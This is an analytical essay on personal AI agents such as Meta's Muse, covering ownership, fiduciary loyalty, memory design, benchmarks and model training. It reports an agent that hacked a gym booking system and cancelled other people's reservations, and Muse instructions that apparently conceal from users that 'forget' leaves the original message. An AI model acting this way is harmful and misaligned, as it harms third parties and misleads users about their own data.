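Meta's best argument against a pause is that rivals abroad would keep developing AI. A prohibition that only American companies obeyed would be a poor one. But Zuckerberg also says that export controls on chips have slowed foreign labs. If governments can slow AI by controlling chips, they have at least one of the tools that an international limit would need. They still lack an agreement, and neither Aguirre's comments nor the 2025 statement shows how to get one.

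Meta's case is stronger against slowing releases without slowing training. If the greatest danger is labs keeping powerful models to themselves, as Zuckerberg thinks, this would increase that danger. Aguirre's pause avoids the problem because it covers development. But the restrictions companies have adopted are mostly on release. According to Platformer, OpenAI and Anthropic both gave their best hacking models to selected defenders first. The exception was Astra, a later OpenAI model, because OpenAI also restricted its use inside the company.

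All these limits leave someone with the power to shut the agent off. In Microsoft's code, it is mostly Microsoft and its business customers, and for Muse it is Meta. The other group of critics thinks this power is the problem.

### Access without ownership

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argued against products like Muse more than a year before Muse came out. They begin with familiar intermediaries, such as lawyers, who represent one side, and matchmakers, who go back and forth between two. Intermediaries also differ in whose interests they advance and how far they determine what the two sides can do. Big digital platforms, such as Amazon's marketplace, are intermediaries that serve themselves and set the terms for everyone else.

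A platform agent is one that a platform company controls and designs for its own benefit. Kapoor and colleagues think it would make existing problems worse because it would know more about users and do more for them. Targeted advertising is aimed at groups, and most people ignore any given advertisement. An agent with years of a user's messages would know her about as well as a close friend does, and could choose when to try to persuade her. People can also still bypass platforms today. Someone who likes an Airbnb can arrange the next visit directly with the owner. If her agent does all the searching and booking, she has fewer chances to notice a better deal.

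Kapoor and colleagues also worry about companies using alignment techniques to enforce their own rules on what people do. Zuckerberg makes the same complaint about a model that wouldn't help with a school's letter. He concludes that Meta should align agents to their users, while Kapoor and colleagues conclude that users need agents no platform controls.

An agent advocate would act only for its user and run on her own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. It could read websites for her and pass on the contents without the tracking, or combine posts from several social networks into one feed. Buyers' and sellers' advocates could deal with each other directly. One of the more ingenious suggestions is that an advocate could read a paid article, judge whether it is worth the price, and provably forget it if it isn't, so that the publisher loses nothing.

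User-owned agents would need public funding, regulation and new institutions. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to fund open models and affordable computing power, because OpenAI or Anthropic could stop supporting these agents at any time. They also want regulators to stop platforms from shutting out rival agents. Each agent would carry credentials showing what it can do and who is responsible for it, and clearinghouses would watch for fraud and collusion when agents trade with each other. It seems a little odd to free people from large institutions by creating so many new ones, but courts and payment systems already do similar work for people.

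They doubted that a good advocate could run entirely on a user's device any time soon. OpenClaw already does this in part, but many people connect it to a company's model, so they own the agent's memory while relying on the company for the model.

Replies to Zuckerberg's essay applied the same objection to Meta's plan. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* welcomes the concern about concentrated power but argues that access is not power. A person can have a free agent and still depend on Meta for the model, the computers, the updates and the rules. In *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, Jeremy Daly, who advises companies on building memory for agents, compares the plan to handing everyone "a terminal connected to the king's computer".

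Both object to the proposed auction for extra computing power. Zuckerberg expects it to direct capacity to whatever people collectively value most. Daly answers that an auction directs capacity to whoever pays most, and Serious Insights gives the example of a company outbidding a rare-disease researcher to train an advertising system. Nearly everything people buy has this drawback, and a free agent could still make a poor person much better off. But it would not give that person the balance of power Zuckerberg promises, because others could pay for a far stronger agent.

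Daly also rejects the choice between superintelligence controlled by a few owners and Meta's version of superintelligence for everyone. Governments could require independent audits, make companies liable for harm, enforce existing privacy law and pay for public research. Legislatures know how to write these measures, though they are less exciting than a pause or a new public AI system.

### What a duty of loyalty would require

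Ownership is one way to make an agent serve its user. Another is to let a company run the agent but legally require the company to be loyal to the user.

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, developed the idea of information fiduciaries in the 2010s. A fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, has to act in the interests of someone who depends on them. Doctors and lawyers learn sensitive things about clients who can't easily judge their work, so the law forbids them to use what they learn against those clients. Balkin argued that large online companies are in a similar position with their users and should owe them duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. Zuckerberg told the law professor Jonathan Zittrain in 2019 that a fiduciary relationship fitted how Facebook thought about its services.

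Loyalty would place heavy demands on an agent's supplier. Suppose a user asks Muse for a particular pair of headphones. One shop sells them for $180 and pays Meta a fee on the sale. Another sells them for $170 and pays no fee. A loyal supplier would have to make the agent choose the cheaper shop, unless the user had some reason to prefer the other. Under the strict rule that courts apply to trustees, Meta could not keep a fee even if the purchase was the best available, unless the user had knowingly agreed to the fee. The rule is strict because a court can rarely tell afterwards whether the money influenced the choice, so the law removes the temptation.

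The duty of loyalty would also apply beyond shopping. Meta could not use what she told her agent about an illness to target ads at her on Instagram, or adjust the model to keep her chatting longer than was good for her. She would also need a record of which options the agent had considered, because without one she could not discover a breach.

The hardest case arises when Meta serves both sides of a negotiation. A man selling his car might tell his Muse he would accept $9,000, while the buyer tells hers she would pay $11,000. Meta's computers would then hold both limits. A human lawyer could not normally represent both sides. With billions of users, Meta would do so constantly, and it would have to keep each agent's information from the other as if the two belonged to rival firms.

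Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, published the best-known objection in 2019. They pointed out that directors of American companies already owe loyalty to shareholders, whose interests conflict with those of users whenever a company profits from surveillance. They also thought the comparison with doctors was flawed, because doctors don't earn most of their income by helping advertisers reach their patients. A duty to users would do little unless it forced the company to change its business. They feared that talk of fiduciaries would distract lawmakers from reducing the companies' power directly.

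Balkin replied that a company's duty to its shareholders never permits it to break the law, so if a statute put users first, directors would have to comply. That seems legally right, but the worry about business models is harder to dismiss, and it applies to Meta with some force. Daly notes that, according to Meta's annual report, "substantially all" of its revenue comes from advertising. Zuckerberg's essay, as PPC Land points out, does not mention Facebook or Instagram, which bring in most of that money.

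The duty still suits an agent better than it suited a social network. People ask an agent to buy, bargain and write on their behalf, which they don't ask of Instagram, and the law has long required human agents who do such things to be loyal. Muse also carries no advertising, so a strict rule would threaten only the merchant fees and any use of its data elsewhere in Meta's business. Meta could accept such a rule and charge users instead, but keeping the agent free for billions of people would then be harder.

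An agent's loyalty to its user does not protect other people. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* describes an Australian man who asked his agent to sign him up for gym classes. The agent got him what he wanted by hacking the reservation system and cancelling other people's bookings. As Serious Insights observes, someone still has to set boundaries on what an agent may do for its owner, and an agent that its owner controls completely has no supplier to set them.

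### Meta's answer on ownership

Meta's best reply is that most people don't want to run their own agent. Zuckerberg's remark about wanting an agent he could give to his mother is a serious point about distribution, because free software that takes an afternoon to install mainly empowers people who enjoy installing software. Kapoor and colleagues concede that platform agents are likely to be more convenient, and that earlier attempts to decentralise computing have often failed. They hope small companies will build advocates for people who don't want to run their own, but acknowledge that those companies would face the same commercial pressures as Meta and might give in to them.

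Owning an agent also does not make it obedient. Kapoor and colleagues say the problem of ensuring an agent's loyalty is far from solved. A user who controls every file on her computer can still have a model that misunderstands her or has goals of its own. Newton's objection on this point applies to user-owned agents as much as to Meta's, and perhaps more, because nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once millions of people have downloaded it, as a company could if it ran the model itself.

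The open models that Meta has promised would help directly, because independent developers can build on them. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg is right about the importance of open models, but that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta-designed systems, even fully open ones.

The promised private mode would address much of the fear of surveillance if outsiders could verify it. Daly complains that the essay gives no design or delivery date for it, and notes that Meta agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty in 2019 for violating an earlier privacy order. But even a perfect private mode would not guarantee that an agent is loyal to its user. Meta could train the agent to prefer certain shops without any employee reading the user's messages.

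### The facts in dispute

Part of this disagreement is about values, such as how much danger to accept for how much freedom. Much of it depends on facts, though, and these are the main ones:

1. How much does an agent need to know about someone to be really useful? Meta expects it to need most of a person's life. If much less will do, narrow tools and agents on a user's own computer give up less than Meta supposes.
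2. Does a good personal agent require a model its supplier has trained? If adapting an open-weight model works nearly as well, small companies can build advocates, and a pause on new models costs users less. If it doesn't, a few large companies will supply almost everyone.
3. Do widely distributed agents keep attackers and powerful institutions in check? Zuckerberg thinks so. Newton and Aguirre expect more systems that nobody controls, while Daly and Serious Insights expect the side with more money to keep its advantage.
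4. Does an agent follow its user's interests when its supplier would earn more from something else, and can the user reliably correct or stop it?
5. Can a supplier run an agent that knows someone intimately without being able to read or exploit what it knows, and can it keep that information from governments and thieves?
6. How much do people come to depend on their agents, and can they still leave? Meta relies on users abandoning agents that serve them badly, and Kapoor and colleagues think an agent's knowledge of its user will make that very hard.

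## What it takes for an agent to know one user

Muse runs on the same few models for everyone. Its information about one person has to come from text that software places in the context window or from extra weights that the supplier trains for that person. Most personal agents rely on text, either a written profile or passages retrieved from old messages.

The dinner party is a good test if the warning is harder to find. Suppose the user wrote to her agent in March, "Lunch with Tom was lovely, but he had to quiz the waiter about sesame. Last time it put him in hospital." She never mentioned it again. In November she asks for a menu for eight people, including Tom, and the agent considers starting with hummus, which contains sesame paste.

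### A written profile

The simplest way for an agent to know its user is to keep a page of notes. After a conversation, a model reads the transcript and writes down anything likely to matter later, such as "vegetarian since 2024". At the start of each new session, the software copies the notes into the context window ahead of the user's request. The user can read and correct the notes. Notes of 2,000 tokens take up less than 1% of the first Muse Spark's context window.

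A model has to predict in March which details will matter in November. It may record the lunch with Tom but omit his sesame allergy. Or it may shorten the remark about the allergy to "Tom is careful about food", which is too vague to show that hummus could kill him.

A longer profile would lose less information but cost more to run. If the agent resends 20,000 tokens of notes at every step, a 100-step task uses an extra 2 million tokens, although suppliers can make repeated text cheaper by storing some of the computation for reuse.

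### Retrieval

Retrieval software keeps the user's original conversations, emails and files, so that relevant details can be selected later, when they are needed. It cuts this material into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. A smaller model, the embedding model, turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Its developers train it so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.

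When a request arrives, the software turns it into a vector q in the same way. It then compares q with each passage's vector d, using the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The software multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the results, and divides by the lengths of both vectors, so that only direction counts. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means the texts have little to do with each other. The software puts the highest-scoring passages, perhaps ten, in the context window.

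A toy example with three-number vectors shows how this can go wrong. The numbers stand roughly for food, people and illness, though real vectors have no such neat labels. If the request for a dinner menu is (2, 1, 0) and a saved hummus recipe is (3, 1, 0), the recipe scores 0.99. The remark about Tom, at (1, 1, 2), scores only 0.55. If the user has saved dozens of recipes, they fill all ten places and the warning never reaches the model.

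If the agent also searches for "medical problems Tom has with food", whose vector is (1, 1, 1), the remark scores 0.94 and the recipe 0.73, so the remark ranks first. Retrieval can find the allergy, but only if the agent searches for one. A careful agent would run this search for every guest before proposing a menu.

Developers can also file notes by person, so that opening Tom's record brings up everything about him, however it is worded. Even then, splitting text into passages can leave "Last time it put him in hospital" in a passage that mentions neither Tom nor sesame.

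### An adapter for each user

A supplier could also put what it knows about a user into a model's weights, but it could not afford a separate copy of a large model for every user. Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open in October. There are 816 billion of them, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), so one copy takes up about 1.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight.

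An adapter is far smaller. The usual kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W alone and adds a correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product is the same size as W, so the supplier can add it to W. The supplier has to train and store only 4,096 × 8 + 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the original. However, the correction can change W in only eight independent directions.

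A model with 32 layers and four such matrices in each has 128 matrices. The adapter then has about 8.4 million numbers, which take up about 17 megabytes at two bytes each. Adapters for 3.6 billion users, roughly the number who open one of Meta's apps each day, would take up about 60 petabytes, or some 2,000 hard drives of 30 terabytes each, before backups. A bigger model would need bigger adapters, but Meta could afford the storage.

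Training the adapters is a bigger problem. If each one took a minute a month on a single AI chip, 3.6 billion users would need 60 million chip-hours a month, enough to keep about 82,000 chips busy full time. An adapter also works properly only with the model it was trained on. Meta released a larger model, Muse Wonder, on 12 October, 40 days after Muse Spark 1.3, and anyone switching to it would have needed a new adapter.

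An adapter would be a poor place to keep Tom's allergy. Training on the user's messages shifts the weights towards whatever recurs in them, such as short emails and a fondness for hummus, so one sentence about sesame hardly changes the weights. The supplier could repeat that sentence many times during training, but something would still have to pick it out in March, as with a profile. Nobody can read the adapter's weights afterwards to check that the allergy is there.

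Alireza Salemi and colleagues built the benchmark LaMP in 2023 from seven tasks, such as predicting how someone will rate a product or writing a headline in a journalist's style. In 2024 Salemi and Hamed Zamani used it to compare retrieval and adapters. Retrieval improved on an unpersonalised model by 14.92% on average, adapters by 1.07%, and the two together by 15.98%. Adapters helped more when a person had more data to train on. Zhaoxuan Tan and colleagues got better results from adapters the same year, but they tested on the benchmark's most active users. Adapters therefore seem useful for capturing the tone and habits of people who write a lot, and much less useful for facts.

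### A reward model that depends on the user

A reward model scores a model's responses, and developers use those scores in post-training. An ordinary reward model learns what people prefer on average. If 60% of users want a short menu and 40% want an elaborate one, it gives the short menu the higher score for everybody.

A user-conditioned reward model takes in a further input u, such as a description of the user or a few of her past choices. It gives each response a score r, and the difference between two scores predicts which response she would pick:

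P(she prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a, u) − r(b, u)))

If menu A scores two points higher than menu B, the model predicts that she will choose A about 88% of the time. An agent could draft several menus and offer the one with the highest score. The supplier can train one such model for everyone, so it needs only a few recorded choices from each new user.

Anikait Singh and colleagues used a related method, FSPO, to train a language model on more than a million synthetic preferences so that it could adapt to a person from a few examples. In a study, real people preferred its answers in about 70% of comparisons. Training on synthetic preferences can therefore help a model adapt to real users.

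But the user in the example loves hummus and has chosen it before, so a reward model fitted to her would give the hummus menu a high score. Tom's allergy is a fact about someone else, so more data about her taste won't reveal it. Rewarding what a user likes can also encourage flattery.

### What Muse stores

Muse relies on written notes. In September, Peter James, a developer, asked his Muse to send him every file it could see, and it sent 6.8 gigabytes. *I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem* (James, 2026) describes a short text file called MEMORY.md, which contains facts, preferences and commitments, along with dated files of daily notes.

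Meta's internal instructions for Muse, which users can also read, explain how Muse keeps its notes. According to TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), Muse updates its pages every hour, both on the user and on people who come up in her chats, messages and emails. The pages on other people cover how she met them, what they have in common and what they have argued about. Muse also reviews the day's conversations each night. Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that the instructions also cover ways to strengthen those relationships.

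This design works fairly well for the dinner. If an hourly update notes the sesame on Tom's page in March, the agent only has to open the guests' pages, and doesn't need a search for "dinner menu" to turn up a remark about a hospital. But in March the model still has to identify the remark as worth keeping.

Everything James and TIME describe is text, with no sign of weights trained for individual users. Meta may use people's interactions to train its models unless they opt out, but that training changes the model everyone shares.

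Meta says more about the aims of Muse Wonder than about how its memory works. *Muse Wonder* (2026) promises "Active Memory", which carries important context from one conversation to another and retrieves what is relevant to the task. That fairly describes what the dinner requires, but profiles and retrieval already aim at the same thing. The training may be the new part. Zuckerberg told the podcast Cheeky Pint that Meta trains its models "end-to-end to be good personal agents" (*Muse Wonder*, 2026), and a model could get better with practice at deciding what to write down and when to search.

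### Remembering what the user said

LongMemEval, which Di Wu and colleagues published in 2024, is the best-known test of this ability. Its 500 questions about long chat histories variously require recalling a single fact, combining several conversations, working out dates, using the latest version of a fact that changed, or admitting that the answer was never given. The histories run to about 115,000 tokens in the standard version and 1.5 million in the larger one.

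In an early trial with short histories, ChatGPT's memory feature answered 58% of questions correctly using GPT-4o. The same model scored 92% when it could read the conversations directly, so most of the errors came from saving and finding the information. By early 2026, the software company Mastra had reached about 95% on the standard version of the test with a small model, GPT-5 mini. Its system has a model compress conversations into dated notes, which stay in the context window much as a profile does.

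So agents can now recall plainly stated facts from a history of this size. But 115,000 tokens is not much. Muse Spark Open can take in a million at once, and many people's email is far longer than that. The questions in LongMemEval also request the fact directly, as in "What is Tom allergic to?", while nobody asks that in the dinner example.

In more recent results from MemoryBench, Meta's own test, Muse Wonder scored 85.6, against 81.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 81.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Meta's Chart Has Muse Wonder 4.1 Points Ahead on Its Own Benchmark* (2026). The site, which is largely run by software, notes that Meta did not say how many questions the test has. With 500 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.3 points if the two sets of errors were independent, so chance alone would produce a lead this large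 fairly often. The Stochastic Parrot's own 24-question test was too easy to help, since Opus 5.5, Astra and two other models all got every answer right.

A model can also have a fact in its context window and fail to use it. PrefEval, published by Siyan Zhao and colleagues in 2025, contains 3,000 preferences on 20 everyday topics. The user states a preference, the conversation moves to other subjects, and the user later asks for something to which the preference applies. After only ten such intervening turns, most of the models followed the preference less than 10% of the time unless reminded. Those models are now old, and the best current ones should do much better. But researchers still treat the gap between remembering a preference and acting on it as a separate problem, as in *Know It, Act on It* (2026).

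### Goals the user never stated

A good human assistant learns much of what they know without being told, for example by noticing that the boss always takes the aisle seat. TIME found that Muse's instructions similarly call for it to infer a user's goals, including those the user has "not said out loud".

PersonaMem, which Bowen Jiang and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether a model can follow a person across up to 60 conversations and then choose the response that suits them best. Leading models at the time answered about half of the four-option questions correctly. They were better at recalling facts than at using them to suggest something new.

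Its successor, PersonaMem-v2, is harder. It has 1,000 invented users and more than 20,000 preferences. *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), which uses the test's implicit questions, explains that the conversations never state the preference being tested, so a model has to infer it from the user's choices, reactions and habits. When Jiang and colleagues released the test in December 2025, leading models, including GPT-5, scored between 37% and 48%.

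They then trained a small model, with 4 billion weights, for this task, and it reached 53%. It reached 55% when given a written memory of 2,000 tokens instead of the full history. The small model beat GPT-5, which suggests that the larger models lacked training for this task more than intelligence. These scores are a year old, which is a long time for this technology, so current agents should do at least this well.

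These tests are possible because the researchers invent the users and so know the right answers. They are also simpler than real life, because an invented user has a fixed list of preferences. A real person may not know whether she wants a new job or just a holiday. If an agent guesses from two complaints about her manager that she wants to leave her job, and records that as a fact, it could start planning around something she never wanted.

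### Preferences that change

Suppose the user has always loved big parties, and the agent is 90% sure she still does. Then she cancels two in a row. Say someone who loves parties cancels 20% of the time and someone who has stopped enjoying them cancels 60% of the time, so each cancellation is three times as likely if she has changed. The odds that she still loves parties start at 9 to 1, drop to 3 to 1 after the first cancellation and are even after the second. The agent should now ask her before it plans a dinner for eight.

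A text profile doesn't include such odds. An entry like "loves big parties" stays there until something rewrites it. A simple remedy is to trust recent notes more than old ones. That works well for a taste in music but terribly for Tom's allergy, which is as dangerous in November as it was in March. So the software has to estimate how long each kind of fact stays true.

Agents already cope well when a user tells them something has changed, which LongMemEval tests among other things. Noticing an unannounced change is harder, and researchers have only recently begun to test it properly. *EvoArena* (2026) includes a version of PersonaMem-v2 in which preferences change in several steps. The changes show up only in behaviour, such as repeated requests, and the model has to apply the latest pattern to a new kind of decision. *HabitusMem* (2026) proposes a "belief memory" for changing preferences.

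### Forgetting on request

Suppose Tom finds out that his medical history is in his friend's agent and asks her to remove it. Meta says that users can always tell Muse to "forget" specific things. For written notes, the software has to find every copy: the March message, Tom's page, the nightly summary, the search index and any backups. It also has to find conclusions drawn from the history, such as a note reading "no tahini when Tom comes", because they can reveal most of what he wanted removed.

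The reliable way to make an agent forget something is to record which notes came from which message, delete the message and rebuild the notes from the remaining messages. TIME found that asking Muse to forget something does not necessarily erase the original message, and that Muse's instructions prohibit it from pointing this out. Unless other software prevents it, a later search or nightly review could find the message and save the fact again.

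TIME also found that Muse agents send general lessons to Meta after removing names and other identifying details. Deleting a note from the user's own machine would not by itself remove a lesson Meta already has.

Removing the message from a model's weights is much harder. If a supplier has trained a shared model on the message, the only certain remedy is to retrain the model without it, which nobody will do for one request. Methods known as unlearning need less computation because they adjust the finished weights. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several in 2024. The models that were supposed to stay useful for other tasks kept about 21% of the knowledge they should have lost. When the researchers rounded each weight to four bits, a common way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%, which suggests that unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge.

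Information about a user is easier to remove from an adapter than from a shared model trained on her messages, because the supplier can discard her adapter and train a new one on her remaining data without changing other users' adapters. Deleting a line from a text file is still much easier.

### Acting unprompted

Meta says Muse can make suggestions unprompted and act on details a user mentioned only once. The best thing the agent could do in November is warn her about the hummus before she asks.

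Deciding when to speak up is a matter of costs and benefits. If a suggestion has a probability p of being right, brings a benefit b when it is right and has a cost c when it is wrong, the agent should make it when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c. That works out as:

p > c / (b + c)

A needless question about Tom takes a few seconds of the user's time. If preventing an allergic reaction is worth at least a thousand times as much as those seconds, the agent should ask even when it estimates only a 0.1% chance of a problem. Before buying something without asking, it should be more than 67% sure that the user will want it, if a bad purchase would hurt her twice as much as a good one would help. Muse asks before it buys anything, so its mistakes do less harm. But a user who gets too many questions will stop reading them, so each additional question does more harm.

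Wang said on Cheeky Pint that his Muse finds and buys him an obscure tea every week from farms in places such as Taiwan and Japan. This takes some knowledge of his taste, but he set the task himself. Working out that someone would like a weekly tea they never asked for is much harder.

In 2024 Yaxi Lu and colleagues trained a model to predict from people's activity when they would accept an offer of help. Its F1 score, which penalises both unwanted offers and missed chances to help, was about 66%. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) now tests personalised and proactive agents together over long interactions. Meta gave no figures at launch for how many of Muse's suggestions users welcome, so its claim so far mainly describes a feature.

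### How much an agent has to know

As of late 2026, agents are good at recalling facts a user stated plainly, at least over histories as long as those in LongMemEval. They sometimes infer unstated goals and notice changes. They can delete individual notes, but nobody has a dependable way to remove one person's facts from a shared model. Agents already act unprompted, but there is little public evidence about how well they do it.

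Even good recall may not be enough for Tom, because the agent has to save the allergy, find it and apply it to the menu. If each step works 95% of the time and the failures are independent, all three work about 86% of the time, so roughly one dinner in seven goes wrong. At 99% a step, it is still about one in 34. Those failure rates are acceptable for choosing tea, but too high when a mistake could cause an allergic reaction.

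The agent could also ask. Adding a question about allergies to the invitation takes almost no effort, and it would catch allergies the user didn't know about. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) applies a similar idea to web agents, which learn to ask for preferences they will need in later tasks. In March, Muse might have asked whether Tom was allergic to sesame and stored a clear answer.

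This weakens Meta's claim that an agent needs to know its user deeply. For bookings, shopping and most dinners, a short profile and a few good questions would probably be enough, and an agent on the user's own computer can keep both. In PersonaMem-v2, 2,000 tokens of notes worked slightly better than a full history, which suggests that even inferred preferences take up little space.

But the model had to read the history to write those notes. An agent meant to notice what its user never says needs to see much of her life, even if it keeps only a page of notes. Meta's case for broad access is therefore strongest for inferring unstated goals and offering unprompted help, the abilities with the least evidence behind them.

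## Does training your own model beat adapting someone else's?

Muse's notes about its user are in plain text, which any capable model can read, so Meta could have run Muse on another company's model. Many OpenClaw users do this with their agents, and Apple plans to do it with Siri. Meta instead trained its own model from scratch, at enormous expense.

### What Meta claims

In the Cheeky Pint interview, Zuckerberg gave two reasons for Meta to build models. He said superintelligence would help the company run itself and build all kinds of things, and that Meta's products depend on "certain mixes of skills" more than other uses of AI do. His example was understanding images and video, which Wang had made a priority from the start. When the host asked whether Meta's huge stock of pictures and video gave it an advantage, Zuckerberg said it was "very helpful".

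These are reasons to expect Meta's models to suit its products, but they don't show that Muse works better than it would if it ran on Claude or GPT. Zuckerberg's favourite use of Muse is as a martial arts coach. It watches him through cameras in his gym and gives him feedback in the one-minute breaks between rounds. He did the same thing with OpenClaw before Muse was working, so some version of it was possible without Muse.

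"Training your own model" can also refer to three different claims:

1. A base model trained from scratch with personal agents in mind works better than a general one.
2. Further training for one product makes an existing model work better in that product.
3. Training a model for each user works better than giving a shared model notes about that user.

A company can accept any of these without the others. Most companies that sell agents could afford further training, but very few could afford a new base model.

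### A base model for finance

The best-known attempt to build a base model for one field is BloombergGPT, which Shijie Wu and colleagues at the financial data company Bloomberg described in March 2023. It had 50 billion weights. About half its training text was financial and came from an archive that no AI company could match. It clearly beat open models of similar size on financial tasks.

OpenAI released GPT-4 about two weeks before the BloombergGPT paper came out. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared the two models using published scores. On chains of questions about company reports, BloombergGPT answered about 43% correctly and GPT-4 answered 76%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out names in financial documents, but GPT-4 did better in most of the other comparisons without special training in finance.

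GPT-4 cost much more to train, so this doesn't show that financial text was useless. A general model trained on the same budget as BloombergGPT would probably have done worse. But a bank choosing a model in 2023 could buy the better one by the token, whatever it had cost to train, and the budgets of general-model developers were growing much faster than Bloomberg's.

Meta is in a stronger position because it can spend as much as developers of general models. It is also training for a much broader purpose. A personal agent has to deal with leases, symptoms, flights and birthday presents, so its base model has to be good at nearly everything, which makes it hard to distinguish from a general model.

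Meta's own research supports this conclusion. For Muse Wonder's release, Meta compared the older Muse Spark 1.3 with Muse Wonder Full, the strongest version of the new model, at several levels of reasoning effort. Meta used the older model's results to predict how well a model would do on unfamiliar tasks, given its score on tasks Meta had trained for. Muse Wonder Full beat that prediction. Meta attributes this to the model's larger, stronger base, and argues that performance on unfamiliar tasks matters especially for personal agents because nobody can anticipate everything people will ask for.

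That seems plausible, but it supports using a strong base model, whoever trained it. If Anthropic or OpenAI has a stronger one, the same reasoning favours renting theirs.

### How Meta's models score

Artificial Analysis combines nine sets of tests into its Intelligence Index. It rebuilt the index on 27 October so that 60% of it depends on private questions or answers, which developers can't easily train for (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A separate test, SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*, gives agents 206 difficult tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design.

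| Model | Developer | Intelligence Index | Cost per index task | GDPx score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | $10.04 | 12.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 | $6.24 | 9.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 55 | $1.27 | 8.4% |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 | $6.95 | 6.8% |

Meta is competitive here but not ahead. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general model, beats Muse Wonder on both tests and costs less than a fifth as much per index task. Muse Wonder Full beats the standard version on GDPx and ranks fourth with 9.0%, but Meta offers it only to subscribers of its coding product. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, so the best general models are now better than those in the table.

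Muse Wonder Full looked stronger when it came out. It scored 56 on the previous version of the index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, according to *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026). Two weeks later, on the new version, Astra scored 57 and no Meta model was in the top six. The older tests may have been easier to train for. The new index also gives a quarter of its weight to science, including research-level physics, which few people need from a personal agent.

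Meta does better on individual tests. In September, the strongest version of Muse Spark 1.3 came first on a test of banking agents with 52%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). The version generally available at the time scored 47%, up from 35% for the model Meta had released a month before, which is rapid progress on the sort of work a personal agent does. But GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, scored 50% on the same test.

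The best evidence for Meta's approach comes from its cheapest model, Muse Ember. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) found that Ember matches the index score of Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, at 36, but costs $0.14 a task against Haiku's $0.41. On a test of routine work across online business software, Ember scored 68%, level with Muse Wonder and GPT-6 Astra but behind Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which led with 78%. Ember takes about three minutes per index task, while Muse Wonder takes almost 15, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta* page.

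Ember also illustrates control over a model's behaviour. It has much less factual knowledge than Haiku, answering 21% of questions correctly against 35%. But it declines to answer 64% of them and gives false answers half as often as Haiku. This trade-off suits an agent that can look things up, but not a chatbot without a search tool.

None of these tests has a model manage a real person's week using their email and calendar. They measure skills that a personal agent needs, but a model could score highest on all of them and still get personal details wrong, such as what food to serve someone.

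### Further training for one product

The evidence for product training is better, and most of it comes from coding. Programs are easy to check automatically, and coding companies have published scores for the same model before and after they trained it.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, starts from the open-weight Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It trains them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, July 2026) reports that this raised Kimi K2.7's score from 30.1% to 42.3% on FrontierCode, a test of realistic programming work. The gain is impressive because Moonshot had already trained that model heavily for coding. Cognition also wrote the test, although Artificial Analysis now uses a later version of it.

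Cognition repeated the process with the newer Kimi K3. The results in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) suggest both how much product training can do and where it stops:

- On FrontierCode, the score rose from 44.2% to 50.0%. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3%, so the training closed about two thirds of the gap.
- On DeepSWE, another programming test, it rose from 68.5% to 73.0%, closing about four fifths of the gap to Astra's 74.1%.
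- On Terminal-Bench 4, which tests work through a computer's command line, it rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. Astra scored 57.9%, so five sixths of the gap remained.

Product training helped by about the same amount each time, so the trained model nearly matched the best where its base model was already close, but remained far behind where the base model was weak. The training also made SWE-2 cheaper than Astra, at about a quarter of the cost on the two programming tests.

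General progress can also overtake product training quickly. Kimi K3 scored 44.2% on FrontierCode before Cognition trained it, more than SWE-1.7 had reached two months earlier with its extra training. Artificial Analysis later measured the next Kimi model, K3.1 Pro, at 67% on Terminal-Bench 4, the best score of any model it tested. Cognition and Artificial Analysis may have run the test differently, but a jump from about 20% to 67% is far larger than any gain from Cognition's training.

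Cognition kept most of its investment anyway, because it could reuse its tasks, grading software and training methods on the next base model. A company that trains its own base model has to pay to train the next one too. This is the strongest practical argument for adapting someone else's model.

Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, similarly built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson of Cursor said in March 2026 that Cursor's own training accounted for about three quarters of the computing that went into the finished model. Adapting a model can therefore take a lot of training.

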